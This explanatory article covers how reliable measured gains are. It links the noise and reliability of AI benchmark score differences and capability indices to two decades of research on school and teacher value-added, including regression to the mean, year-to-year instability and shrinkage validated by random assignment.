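# How reliable measured gains in AI capability are, and what teacher value-added research shows about them

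## What a gain score is and why it is less reliable than the scores behind it

A gain score is a score after some change minus the score before it, or one system's score minus that of another used for comparison. The earlier or comparison score is the baseline. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who also call a gain a delta, use gains to judge training methods, new versions of a model, and agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. Education researchers spent about two decades on the same kind of number. They estimated the "value added" by a teacher from the progress of the teacher's students on tests, and they argued over how far to trust the result. Part of that argument concerned arithmetic. A gain contains the errors of both scores, and it often loses much of the real variation that made each score informative.

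Suppose an agent solves 155 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, for a score of 31%. Its developers change its instructions and test it again, and it solves 165 tasks, or 33%. Each score comes from one run, a single complete pass through the tasks. The agent would probably not have solved exactly 155 tasks twice even without the change, so the developers can conclude little from the two-point gain about whether the change helped until they know how large a difference chance alone tends to produce.

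### The noise in a difference

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, lists four sources of chance error in a benchmark score: the format of the prompt, the randomness with which a model generates its answers, disagreement among the people or models that grade them, and the choice of tasks, since any benchmark is a sample from a much larger set of possible problems. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes each measurement as the true value plus an error, using a person's height as the example. If the ruler has no bias, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

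If each task on a benchmark is scored as solved or unsolved, the standard error of the overall score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. This formula treats the tasks as independent draws from a larger pool. With 500 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

Now call the baseline X and the later score Y. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard error, and the variance of a difference is

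Var(Y − X) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The two variances add, although the scores subtract, because an error in either score can raise or lower the difference. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two errors tend to go in the same direction. If the two runs use separate sets of tasks, the covariance is zero, and the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of √(2.2² + 2.2²), about 3.2 points. At 31% and 33%, the standard error is slightly lower, 2.9 points. The 95% interval around the agent's two-point gain then runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 7.8. Two equally good agents would score at least two points apart about half the time. To reduce the standard error to one point, the developers would need about 4,350 tasks in each run.

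That calculation overstates the error in the gain, because both scores came from the same 500 tasks. A hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels the error they share. The standard error of the gain then depends on how many tasks changed result. Suppose 30 tasks went from failed to solved and 20 went the other way. The gain is still two points, and its standard error is 1.4 points. If 60 tasks were won and 50 lost, the gain would be the same but its standard error would be 2.1. The standard error would fall as low as 0.6 only if nearly all the changes ran in one direction, such as ten won and none lost, and the two points would then be fairly strong evidence of improvement. A reader who sees only "31%" and "33%" cannot tell these cases apart. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, made much the same distinction for psychological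 tests, between "linked" observations made under shared conditions and independent ones.

### Why a gain is less reliable than either score

A standard error describes the uncertainty in a single gain. Often we want to compare many gains, for example to find which of twenty training methods, or which of a district's teachers, helped most. These comparisons depend on reliability, the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects real differences rather than noise.

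Suppose a group of students takes a test in the autumn and another in the spring. Scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, so their variance is 100. Each test has a reliability of 0.9, so 90 units of that variance reflect real differences among the students and 10 are error. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, so their covariance is 80. The formula above gives the gains a variance of 100 + 100 − 160 = 40. The errors on the two tests are independent, so they contribute 10 + 10 = 20 of those 40 units. Half of the variance in the gains is therefore error, and the gains have a reliability of only 0.5, even though both tests are highly reliable.

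The same steps, with the two spreads equal and the errors independent, give the classical formula:

reliability of the gain = (average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation).

If each test has a reliability of 0.9 and the two scores correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the gain is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. It would be 0.8 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.85, and zero at 0.9. Students who are strong in autumn are mostly strong in spring, and this lasting difference among students is what makes each test reliable. Subtracting one score from the other cancels that difference but not the errors in the two tests. *The reliability paradox*, a paper on cognitive tasks, gives this as the main reason why differences between two conditions tell individuals apart so poorly, with the combined error of two measurements as a lesser reason.

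Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, points out that careful evaluators create the conditions that make gain scores less reliable: a stable instrument, two occasions close together, and a modest true change. Mohiyeddini also notes that most published studies that use difference scores report neither the reliability of the original scores nor the correlation between them. AI evaluation closely fits the conditions Mohiyeddini describes. Someone who applies a small change to each of twenty models and tests them all on the same benchmark the same afternoon should expect the before and after scores to correlate very highly.

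Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, object that textbooks apply the formula under the least favourable assumptions. When the two tests are equally reliable, the gain is least reliable if both sets of scores have the same spread. A treatment that works often widens the spread, because it helps some people more than others. If the spring scores in the example had twice the standard deviation of the autumn scores, the same reliability of 0.9 and correlation of 0.8 would give a gain with a reliability of 0.72. Errors on tests taken close together may also be positively correlated, in which case the classical formula understates the gain's reliability.

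A high correlation between the two scores helped the agent's developers but hurt the students' teacher because it came from different sources in the two cases. The agent's scores shared error from the 500 common tasks, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that error, which makes the gain more precise. The students' scores shared ability, so the subtraction removes much of the real variation and leaves less of it relative to the noise.

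Williams and Zimmerman argue persuasively that gains need not be unreliable, because more precise scores give more reliable gains. If the school could average five independent repetitions of each test, the error variance of each score would fall from 10 to 2. The real variance in the gains would stay at 20, so their reliability would rise to 20/24, or 0.83. But a small gain between two single, noisy measurements is still unreliable.

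Gains can be real even when their reliability is low. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on psychophysiological measurement, describes the extreme case, in which everyone changes by the same amount. If a training method raised every model's score by exactly five points, the true gains would not vary, so their reliability would be zero even though every model had improved. A developer needs a standard error to judge whether a change helped, and also needs to know the reliability when choosing the best of twenty changes.

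Gain scores have another defect, which Cronbach and Furby put first. The baseline is subtracted to get the gain, so bad luck in the baseline looks like progress. If the agent's true rate was 33% all along and the first run came out two points low, the whole gain is error in the "before" score. In *The Measurement of Growth*, Lord (1956) had already found plain subtraction inadequate for similar reasons and derived a regression formula that estimates a student's true gain from both scores.

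### Where AI developers rely on gains

A paper on a new training method usually compares a model's score with the method to its score without it. Self-improving agents, which rewrite their own code or instructions, depend on gains more directly. They try a modification, measure the result, and keep the modification if the score went up. They can then build on that modification without a person checking the gain first.

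Companies present successive releases in the same way, and some of these gains are much larger than any plausible noise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 10.3% for the model's predecessor. Even if the benchmark had only 100 tasks, the standard error of an unpaired difference would be about 5.5 points, compared with a gain of 60. But faults in a benchmark can also distort a gain, and the standard error does not account for them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. The standard error of that difference is about two points. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, for instance because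 the tests rejected correct solutions or accepted incomplete ones.

Gains between neighbouring releases are often much smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index and gives a 90% interval for each model. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval overlaps both of the others, but the intervals for o1 and o3 do not overlap. True progress accumulates from release to release while the noise in each score stays about the same size, so a gain over several releases is easier to establish than a gain from one release to the next.

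Safety decisions rest partly on such numbers. OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, concludes that the model does not cross this threshold. One reason is that Anthropic sees no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its pace of progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same finding.

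Part of the evidence for Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Claude Opus 5, the previous best, scores 160.73, with an interval from 157.35 to 167.11. The gain is therefore 1.25 points, while each score's interval is about ten points wide. Anthropic obtained the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals reflect how much the scores depend on the choice of benchmarks, but not how much they would vary if the same models were run on the same benchmarks again. The overlap alone does not prove that there was no real gain, because the errors in the two scores move together to the extent that the models share benchmarks. Testing the gain would require computing the difference between the scores in every refit and taking the interval of those differences,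 but the card gives intervals only for the scores.

Anthropic bases its conclusion on the trend over many releases and on internal measures of research speed, many of them confidential, rather than on those 1.25 points. That is sensible, because acceleration is a change in the gain, which is harder to measure than the gain itself. With three successive scores X, Y and Z, the change in the gain is (Z − Y) − (Y − X), so the middle score counts twice. If each score has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the standard error is 3.2 points for a gain and 5.5 for the change in the gain. A trend line through many models reduces the noise but takes longer to show a change.

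### What a value-added model does

Schools cannot judge two teachers simply by comparing their classes' average scores, because one teacher may have started with stronger students. A value-added model is meant to account for that difference. Economists already used "value added" for the value that each stage of production adds to a product. In education, Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015) explain in *Value-Added Modeling*, the working assumption is that a student's earlier score roughly sums up everything that shaped the student until then: family, past schools and, in some models, ability. Later changes in the score can then provide some evidence about the current teacher.

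In one common version, the researcher predicts each student's score this year from last year's score, usually together with other information such as family income and language status. The researcher then subtracts each student's predicted score from the actual score and averages these differences, called residuals, over a teacher's class.

In a hypothetical district, the average score is 50 in both years, and each point above or below 50 last year predicts 0.7 of a point above or below 50 this year. (Koedel and colleagues put the usual coefficient between 0.6 and 0.8.) A teacher has three students, who scored 30, 40 and 50 last year. The model predicts 36, 43 and 50 for them. They actually score 37, 47 and 48, so the residuals are +1, +4 and −2, and the teacher's value-added estimate is their average, +1. The raw gains are +7, +7 and −2, an average of +4. The three-point difference between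 the averages is progress that the model expects of students with low earlier scores under an average teacher. Some researchers use a simpler model that fixes the coefficient at one, so that each student's outcome is the raw gain, which in this class would overstate the teacher's effect.

Other versions of the value-added model differ in detail. Jacobs and Wallach describe one, from a system widely used across the United States, that treats a student's score as the district average plus the effects of the current teacher and all earlier ones, each weighted by the share of the teaching that teacher did. Many versions also move each estimate towards the average teacher's, with the largest adjustments to the noisiest estimates. All of them assume that changes in test scores are a fair stand-in for good teaching, and this assumption can't be tested with the model itself. AI evaluators make a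 similar assumption whenever they treat a benchmark score as a measure of capability.

### Matching the two fields

The parts of a value-added model have fairly natural counterparts in AI evaluation.

| In a school | In AI evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Training method, or agent | A method acts on the system under test; a teacher acts on the students who take the test |
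| Students | Benchmark tasks | Students learn and remember; tasks stay as they were |
| School year | Run | A year happens once |
| Earlier score | Baseline | An evaluator can measure the baseline at any time, even after the change |
| Students a teacher happens to get | Tasks, tools and computing budget a system happens to get | An evaluator can usually make these equal |

Teacher value-added scores and AI gains are most alike in how they are calculated. In both fields, analysts average noisy results over a few dozen or a few hundred students or tasks, compare the average with an expected result, and credit the difference to one cause. The two are less alike in how well their reliability can be estimated. A large district has hundreds of teachers, enough to estimate how much they really differ, while a paper on a training method may report three or four gains. Its readers can work out a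 rough standard error from the number of tasks, but they have almost no basis for estimating how much of the spread among such gains is real.

The main advantage of measuring gains in AI rather than in teaching is that the test can be repeated from the same starting point. An evaluator can restore an AI system to the same state, run it on the same tasks as often as the budget allows, and run the old version beside the new one. A class can't repeat the year from where it started, with the same teacher or a different one. Education researchers therefore have to infer from records what students would have scored with another teacher, while AI developers can often measure the equivalent comparison directly. When a gain based on single runs is too noisy to interpret, it is largely because the developers chose not to pay for more runs.

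Repeating the test helps only to an extent. Repeated runs average out the variation from one run to the next, but they don't correct for the choice of those particular 500 tasks, or for a baseline that had worse instructions or less computing time. The old version may also be unavailable, since companies update and withdraw the models they offer online. And repeating a test costs far less than repeating the training. A developer who runs a finished model ten times learns a good deal about that model, but would have to train another one to find out whether the same method would produce an equally good model again.

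## The case that a single year's gain says little about a teacher

A class cannot repeat its year, so education researchers had to judge the noise in a gain from later years' results. A school or teacher that really speeds up students' progress should do so again the next year with different students, while good luck should mostly disappear. Much of the evidence against single-year gains comes from comparing one year's gains with the next year's. Koedel and colleagues name instability and bias as the two most prominent objections to using value added to evaluate teachers.

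Some of the clearest figures are for whole schools. In 2001 California spent nearly $700 million on rewards tied to test scores, including bonuses of up to $25,000 for teachers in the schools that had improved most. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of the same year required every state to test children in grades three to eight and to intervene in schools that missed their targets. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, examined how much of what these systems measured would last another year.

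### How much of a school's score lasts

Differences between schools account for only 10 to 15% of the variance in students' test scores, and the median American elementary school has 69 students in a grade. These two facts alone make a school's average hard to interpret. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and schools account for 12.5% of the variance, the schools' averages have a standard deviation of √0.125, or 0.35, and the average of 69 students has a standard error of √(0.875/69), or 0.11. For a school in the middle of the ranking, the 95% interval runs from about the 27th percentile to the 73rd. Kane and Staiger give roughly the 25th to the 75th.

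They then turned to North Carolina, which had tested every grade for years. A longer paper, Kane and Staiger (2002) in the *Brookings Papers on Education Policy*, describes records of nearly 300,000 students in grades three to five. The records had no identification numbers, so the economists linked each student's scores across years by date of birth, race and gender.

States measured schools in three ways. The level is the average score of a school's fourth-graders. The cohort change is this year's fourth-grade average minus last year's, so it compares different children. The student gain is the average progress of the same children from the end of third grade to the end of fourth, and is the closest of the three to value added.

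When a change in a school's scores is due to noise, it tends to reverse the next year. Suppose the scores in three successive years, X, Y and Z, were pure noise with the same variance v. A lucky Y would raise the first change, Y − X, and lower the second, Z − Y. The two changes would have a covariance of −v and a variance of 2v each, so their correlation would be −0.5. If every change were permanent, the correlation would be zero. Kane and Staiger found a correlation of −0.37 for changes in fourth-grade maths scores, and so estimated that 74% of the variance in those changes was temporary. For year-to-year changes in the student gain, the correlation was −0.45 and the temporary share was 90%.

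They also split the variance of the scores themselves. Maths levels one year apart correlated at 0.77, and student gains at 0.41. With each further year between scores, the correlation fell by about 10% for levels and 20% for gains. Kane and Staiger read this slow decline as real change in the schools, as teachers leave and the curriculum is revised. Luck in one year is no more related to luck the next year than to luck five years later, so its full effect on the correlation already appears at a one-year gap. Without luck, the slow decline alone would have given one-year correlations of 0.9 for levels and 0.8 for gains. Kane and Staiger attribute the shortfall to passing factors, which account for 13% of the variance in levels (0.9 − 0.77) and 39% of the variance in gains (0.8 − 0.41).

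Subtracting the observed year-to-year correlation of 0.41 from 1 attributes 59% of the variance in gains to noise, which is probably an overstatement. If the lasting part of a gain has a year-to-year correlation of 0.8, the observed correlation should be 0.8 times that part's share of the variance. The share is then 0.41/0.8, or 51%, which leaves 49% for temporary factors.

School size matters a good deal, as Kane and Staiger's estimates of the passing share show:

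| Measure (fourth grade) | Smallest fifth of schools | Largest fifth of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 27% | 13% |
| Student gain | 56% | 34% |
| Cohort change | more than 80% | more than 60% |

Test score levels look far more dependable than gains, but much of their stability may come from the neighbourhood a school serves. A school in a wealthy district draws similar children and scores well every year, however it teaches them. Measuring gains removes much of that advantage and, with it, much of the stability.

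Testing more students removes only some of the noise. The largest fifth of schools had about four times as many students as the smallest fifth. If the noise came only from which children happened to be in the grade, four times the students would cut its variance to a quarter, and a temporary share of 80% of the total variance would fall to about 50%. The actual share stayed above 60%. Some luck affects a whole class or school at once, and Kane and Staiger's examples include a disruptive student, bad weather and a dog barking in the parking lot on the day of the test.

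### Why small schools fill both ends of a ranking

Starting in 1997, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest average growth each year. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, and they were 23 times as likely to win as the largest tenth. Average maths gains did not differ significantly by school size, but the variance of the gains was more than four times as large among the smallest schools as among the largest. The state also sent assistance teams to its weakest schools, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%.

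A high threshold exaggerates the effect of noise. Suppose all schools are equally good and a prize goes to any school whose measured gain is at least 0.2 above the average. A small school with a standard error of 0.1 wins if chance raises its measured gain by at least two standard errors, which happens about once in 44 tries. A school with four times as many students has a standard error of 0.05, so it wins only if chance raises its gain by at least four standard errors, which happens about once in 30,000.

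People readily find reasons for such results. In 1999 Provincetown showed the greatest improvement in Massachusetts, and the *Boston Globe* ran a long story on how the town had changed its educational strategies. Just 22 students had taken the test, but that number appeared only in the detailed table of results.

Noise can also hurt schools, especially under rules that require several successes at once. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina students proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70%. Yet only 11% of the state's schools improved in maths five years running, and fewer than 2% did so in both maths and reading. Early drafts of No Child Left Behind required improvement every year and would have failed the rest. Congress rewrote the rule after an analysis of this kind. California required improvement in each sizeable ethnic or low-income group within a school, which Kane and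 Staiger compare to flipping a coin for every group and rewarding only the schools that get heads each time. Among the smallest schools, diverse ones were little more than half as likely to win a reward as homogeneous ones, although their overall growth was slightly larger.

### Regression to the mean, and how Chile's cutoff exposed it

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme noisy measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. A school with a very low score probably has a low true level and also had some bad luck. The true level stays, but the bad luck probably won't recur, so the next score tends to be higher. If the true level doesn't change, the expected recovery is

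(1 − reliability) × distance from the average.

In North Carolina's smallest schools, about 27% of the variance in score levels was temporary. A school of that size that scored ten points below average should rise by about 2.7 points the next year without any help, and one that scored ten points above average should fall by as much. For the same reason, most of this year's lowest-scoring schools will also have scored higher last year.

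This makes it hard to tell whether help for weak schools works, because the schools that get help are the ones whose scores were already likely to rise. In *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions*, Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005) studied Chile's 900 Schools Program (P-900), which gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a cutoff. Those schools' scores then rose faster than other schools' scores, and the programme looked like a great success.

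Regression to the mean can make a programme look more effective than it is. Suppose the average score is 60, scores have a reliability of 0.7, and every school scoring below 50 enters a programme that truly adds two points. These schools average 45 at the start. They rise by 6.5 points, of which 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 come from regression to the mean and two from the programme. The other schools average 63 and fall by 0.9 through regression to the mean. An evaluator who subtracts one group's change from the other's will credit the programme with 7.4 points, nearly four times its real effect. Adding more schools doesn't remove the error, because it comes from choosing schools by their low scores.

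Chay and colleagues dealt with this by comparing schools just below the cutoff with schools just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. In the example, a school that scored 49.9 and one that scored 50.1 are both about ten points below the average, so both should recover about three points. Only the first gets the programme, and it rises by five points. The two-point difference is the programme's true effect. Expected recovery changes smoothly with the starting score, but access to the programme changes abruptly at the cutoff, so any jump in gains there must come from the programme, provided nothing else changes at that score.

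The conventional comparison overstated the effect of P-900. At the cutoff, Chay and colleagues still found a significant improvement, but a much smaller one than people had widely believed. Their result is often and rightly cited as a warning about noise, but it also shows that a real effect can remain after the noise is corrected for. The estimate applies most directly to schools near the cutoff, so it is less informative about the programme's effect on the very weakest schools.

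### From schools to single teachers

An elementary teacher usually has one class a year, far fewer students than even a small school, so we would expect a teacher's measured gain to be noisier than a school's. McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009) measured this noise for maths teachers in five large Florida districts over five school years in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*. They left out any teacher with fewer than 15 tested students in a year. With fewer than five students, the standard error of a teacher's estimate was about half the standard deviation of students' scores or more, which would obscure any plausible difference between teachers.

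Even after that exclusion, the estimates for the same teacher in successive years correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools, where teachers see several classes a day. McCaffrey and colleagues worked out what such correlations mean for a ranking. If estimates are normally distributed, the teachers who rank in the top fifth one year should be spread like this the next:

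| Rank the following year | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 32% | 56% |
| Second fifth | 24% | 26% |
| Middle fifth | 19% | 12% |
| Fourth fifth | 15% | 5% |
| Bottom fifth | 10% | 1% |

Random rankings would put 20% in every row. At a correlation of 0.3, a top ranking is therefore somewhat informative, but a quarter of the teachers who earn one will be in the bottom two-fifths a year later. Results from San Diego were similar. McCaffrey and colleagues cite earlier work by Koedel and Betts in which 35% of the top fifth stayed there and 30% dropped into the bottom two-fifths. When the same teachers were ranked with a simpler model, which did not adjust for fixed differences between schools and between students, 50% of the top fifth stayed there. Rankings in Chicago were more stable, with 57% of the top quarter staying in it.

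The Florida researchers then split the variance much as Kane and Staiger had for schools. Between 30 and 60% of the variation among teachers' estimates was sampling error, which comes from chance in individual students' scores. Education Next's *Sizing Up Test Scores* lists distractions, the student's mood and a lucky selection of questions among its sources. Only about half of the remaining variation persisted from year to year among elementary teachers, and about 70% among middle school teachers. The rest was specific to one teacher in one year. It may have come from the chemistry of a class, from a test that happened to match what the teacher had emphasised, or from better teaching that year. Changes in experience, qualifications and training explained less than 1% of it in elementary schools.

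For elementary teachers, these figures imply that only 20 to 35% of the variation in a single year's estimates reflects something lasting about the teacher. I think this is the sceptics' best number only if whoever uses the estimates wants to measure what is lasting.

A district that pays a bonus for this year's work can reasonably count a good year even if it won't be repeated, but to decide on tenure, it needs to know how well the teacher will perform in future years.

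The choice of model also affects stability. Estimates that predict this year's score from last year's, with a coefficient fitted to the data, were more stable than plain gains. Their correlation between years was 0.10 to 0.14 higher in elementary schools and about 0.23 higher in middle schools. But a stable estimate can still be wrong. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that the unadjusted average score of a teacher's class would probably be very stable, because many teachers get the same kind of students every year.

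Goldhaber and Hansen found similar instability in North Carolina, where correlations between successive years were about 0.3 in reading and 0.5 in maths. In *Is It Just a Bad Class?* (2013), they followed teachers for up to ten years and rejected the idea that a teacher's performance is fixed, although part of it persisted across the whole period. This complicates the sceptics' case a little, because if teachers really change, some of the movement in the rankings is accurate. It also means that an old estimate is a poor guide to the present, however precise it was.

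Papay (2011), in *Different Tests, Different Answers*, estimated the same teachers' value added over the same period with three different reading tests that a large urban district had given its students. The rank correlations between the results ranged from 0.15 to 0.58, so many teachers would have moved up or down the ranking if the district had picked another test. Measurement error and the time of year when students took the tests mattered more than differences in the tests' content, which Papay found did not explain the disagreement. If students take a test in autumn, for instance, the teacher's estimate includes whatever they learned or forgot over the summer.

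### How many teachers a rating would misclassify

Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimated how often a district would misclassify teachers in the upper elementary grades, which can't be read directly from a correlation. A district that singles out teachers whose estimates differ enough from the average can make two kinds of mistake. It can single out a teacher who is actually average, or miss one who differs by an amount that matters, which a 2010 version of the work set at roughly three months of learning in maths. A stricter threshold reduces the first kind of mistake and increases the second, so Schochet and Chiang reported the rate at which the two are equal. It was about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three.

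The two error rates are equal when the threshold lies halfway between the average and the difference that matters. An error rate of 35% with one year of data means that the threshold is only 0.39 standard errors from each. Using three years of data divides the standard error by √3, which increases that distance to 0.67 standard errors and lowers the error rate to 25%. With ten years of data, the error rate would still be about 11%.

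These rates apply only to teachers who are exactly average or exactly three months away from average. Schochet and Chiang also calculated overall error rates, which include teachers who are further from the threshold and easier to classify. Those were about 20% with one year of data and 10% with three. Quoting the 35% as the share of all a district's teachers who would get the wrong rating therefore overstates the problem. But the calculation covers only chance error. It assumes that the model is right on average and that a teacher's true performance stays the same over the years measured. Goldhaber and Hansen's results cast some doubt on the second assumption.

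### Whether other measures of job performance are steadier

Defenders of value added reply that the sceptics demand more stability than almost any measure of work achieves. McCaffrey and colleagues themselves call their estimates "moderately stable" and consistent with measures of productivity in other occupations, which employers use all the time. A district that discarded value added would still have to decide who gets tenure, and the other evidence it relied on might be no better.

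Performance measures in other occupations are similarly noisy, which is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore test scores altogether but a weaker defence of relying on one year. That noise does not reduce the number of misclassified teachers, and an employer who dismissed people over one bad year's figures would make similar mistakes. How much the noise matters depends on how the district uses the scores. Kane and Staiger accept that noisy scores can still be useful for incentives, because a state can give them less weight. They are stricter about using scores to find best practice, because a district that copies its top-ranked school may spread methods that never worked, and a smaller bonus would not prevent that. They recommend combining several years of results. Many defenders of value added also favour this, often together with shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average.

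Some AI evaluators similarly argue that a difference of a few benchmark points between single runs of two systems should not count as progress until repeated runs show how much each system's score varies by chance.

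## The case that averaged and shrunken gains are informative

Defenders of value added mostly accept the sceptics' figures for noise. They argue that a noisy estimate can still be a good forecast if users discount it by the right amount. Suppose a teacher's class gains four points more than expected in one year. The best forecast for the teacher's next class is usually somewhere between zero and four extra points, and a district can calculate it from a few years of records.

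### The shrinkage formula

Shrinkage, the standard method, calculates this forecast as

estimate = group mean + weight × (measured gain − group mean)

weight = true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

The true variance is the variance of teachers' real effects, and the noise variance is the squared standard error of a measured gain. The weight is therefore the reliability of the measured gains. If the gains were all noise, the weight would be zero and every teacher's estimate would be the group mean.

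This weight gives the smallest average squared error. Set the group mean to zero and call the weight w. A measured gain is the teacher's true effect plus noise, so the forecast misses the true effect by

true effect − w × (true effect + noise) = (1 − w) × true effect − w × noise.

If the noise is unrelated to the true effect, the average squared error is (1 − w)² × true variance + w² × noise variance. Lowering the weight w reduces the error from noise but removes more of the real differences between teachers. The error is smallest when (1 − w) × true variance equals w × noise variance, and solving for w gives the formula.

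Suppose teachers' true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measured gain has a standard error of 3. The weight on each measured gain is 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31, so a teacher with a measured gain of 4 gets an estimate of 1.2. Across all teachers, the shrunken estimates have a typical error of 1.7 points. The unadjusted gains have a typical error of 3 points, which is worse than the 2 points from assuming that every teacher is average.

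The raw gain is unbiased in the sense that the average of many repeated measurements would approach the teacher's true effect. But the district has only one result for each teacher, and high results tend to regress to the mean. If true effects and noise are both normally distributed, teachers whose measured gains are four points above average have true effects that average 1.2 points. Defenders call the shrunken estimate an unbiased forecast because it is right on average for such a group.

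Nobody observes the true effects, but a district can estimate their variance from the covariance between two years' results, which reflects only what lasts.

Averaging T years of results divides the noise variance by T, which raises the weight. In the example, the weights change like this:

| Years averaged | Weight | Estimate if the average measured gain is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
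| 3 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 3.3 |

Averaging a teacher's results over several years reduces noise that a larger class would not. *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (Kane and Staiger, 2008) divides the noise in Los Angeles teachers' results into noise specific to each student and noise shared by a whole class in a given year. In maths, teachers' lasting effects had a standard deviation of 0.219, measured in standard deviations of student scores, and the shared classroom noise had one of 0.177. Even with an infinitely large class, one year of results would therefore get a weight of only about 0.6. Four years of such classes would get 0.86.

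The table assumes that a teacher's true effect stays the same, but Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, found that it drifts. In elementary maths, a class's results had a reliability of 0.43 for predicting the same teacher's results one year later, but only 0.25 seven years later. They therefore gave recent years more weight, which deals with much of the problem Goldhaber and Hansen had raised about old estimates.

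### Testing the forecasts with random assignment

The formula removes the average effect of luck, but a forecast could still be wrong if some teachers regularly got students who would have progressed faster with any teacher. The most direct check is to make forecasts from ordinary records, assign classes to teachers at random, and see whether the forecasts come true.

Kane and Staiger tested value-added estimates in an experiment with 78 pairs of elementary classrooms and 3,194 students. For each pair of teachers, the principal drew up two class lists and had to be equally satisfied with either assignment. The district then chose at random which teacher got which list. Kane and Staiger had already estimated each teacher's value added from the four years before the experiment. If those estimates were right on average, a teacher whose estimate was 0.2 higher than the other's should have had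 a class that scored 0.2 higher at the end of the year, and a regression of actual differences on predicted differences should have had a slope of one.

They tried several ways of calculating value added and shrank the results each time:

| Basis of the forecast | Slope in maths | Slope in English |
|---|---|---|
| Average end-of-year scores, unadjusted | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Plain gains | 0.79 | 0.77 |
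| Scores adjusted for earlier scores, student background and classmates | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Scores compared with the same student's average in other years | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Unadjusted scores predicted differences about twice as large as the real ones, and the comparison with each student's own average predicted differences about half as large. Shrinkage could not correct either model. The slopes in the two middle rows are close to one. We would expect them to be slightly below one, since about 15% of the students had changed teachers by the time of the test.

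However, the experiment was small. The 95% interval for the adjusted maths forecast is about 0.51 to 1.20, which is consistent with no bias but also with forecasts that exaggerate differences between teachers by a factor of two. The teachers were also unusually experienced, averaging 15.6 years in the classroom, and worked in schools whose principals had agreed to take part.

Kane and Staiger also estimated how much of the real variation the forecasts captured. Luck affected scores in the experimental classes too, so even perfect knowledge of the teachers' effects would have explained only about 43% of the variation in the differences in maths scores. The best forecasts explained 23%, just over half of what was possible.

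The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, ran a much larger test in six school districts. In *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) combined value added, scores for recorded lessons, and student surveys from the 2009–10 school year. For the following year they randomly assigned class lists among teachers of the same grade and subject in the same school. The main sample had 1,181 teachers in grades four to eight.

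Many schools didn't keep to the assignments, and the share of students who stayed with their assigned teacher ranged from 66% in Dallas to 27% in Memphis. Comparing students by the teachers they actually had would have brought back the sorting that the experiment was meant to remove, so Kane and colleagues used a method called instrumental variables, which estimates the effect from the random assignment itself. Suppose students whose assigned teacher is rated 10 points higher end up with actual teachers who are rated 3 points higher on average, and score 3 points higher. Both differences come from the random assignment, and their ratio, 3/3, gives the effect of one rating point.

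The combined measure had a slope of 0.955, with a 95% interval from 0.714 to 1.196. Value added alone had a slope of 1.148. Without shrinkage, the value-added estimates had a slope of only 0.43. These estimates were informative, but the students' scores differed by less than half as much as the estimates implied. The results were weaker in English, where the interval for the combined measure ran from 0.28 to 1.11.

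Kane and colleagues also gave some students different tests, including a maths test of conceptual understanding. A teacher predicted by the original measure to raise state test scores by one unit raised scores on these other tests by about 0.66 units. So the forecasts are unlikely to have picked out only teachers who were good at preparing students for one exam, though the smaller effect suggests that some of the advantage was specific to the state test.

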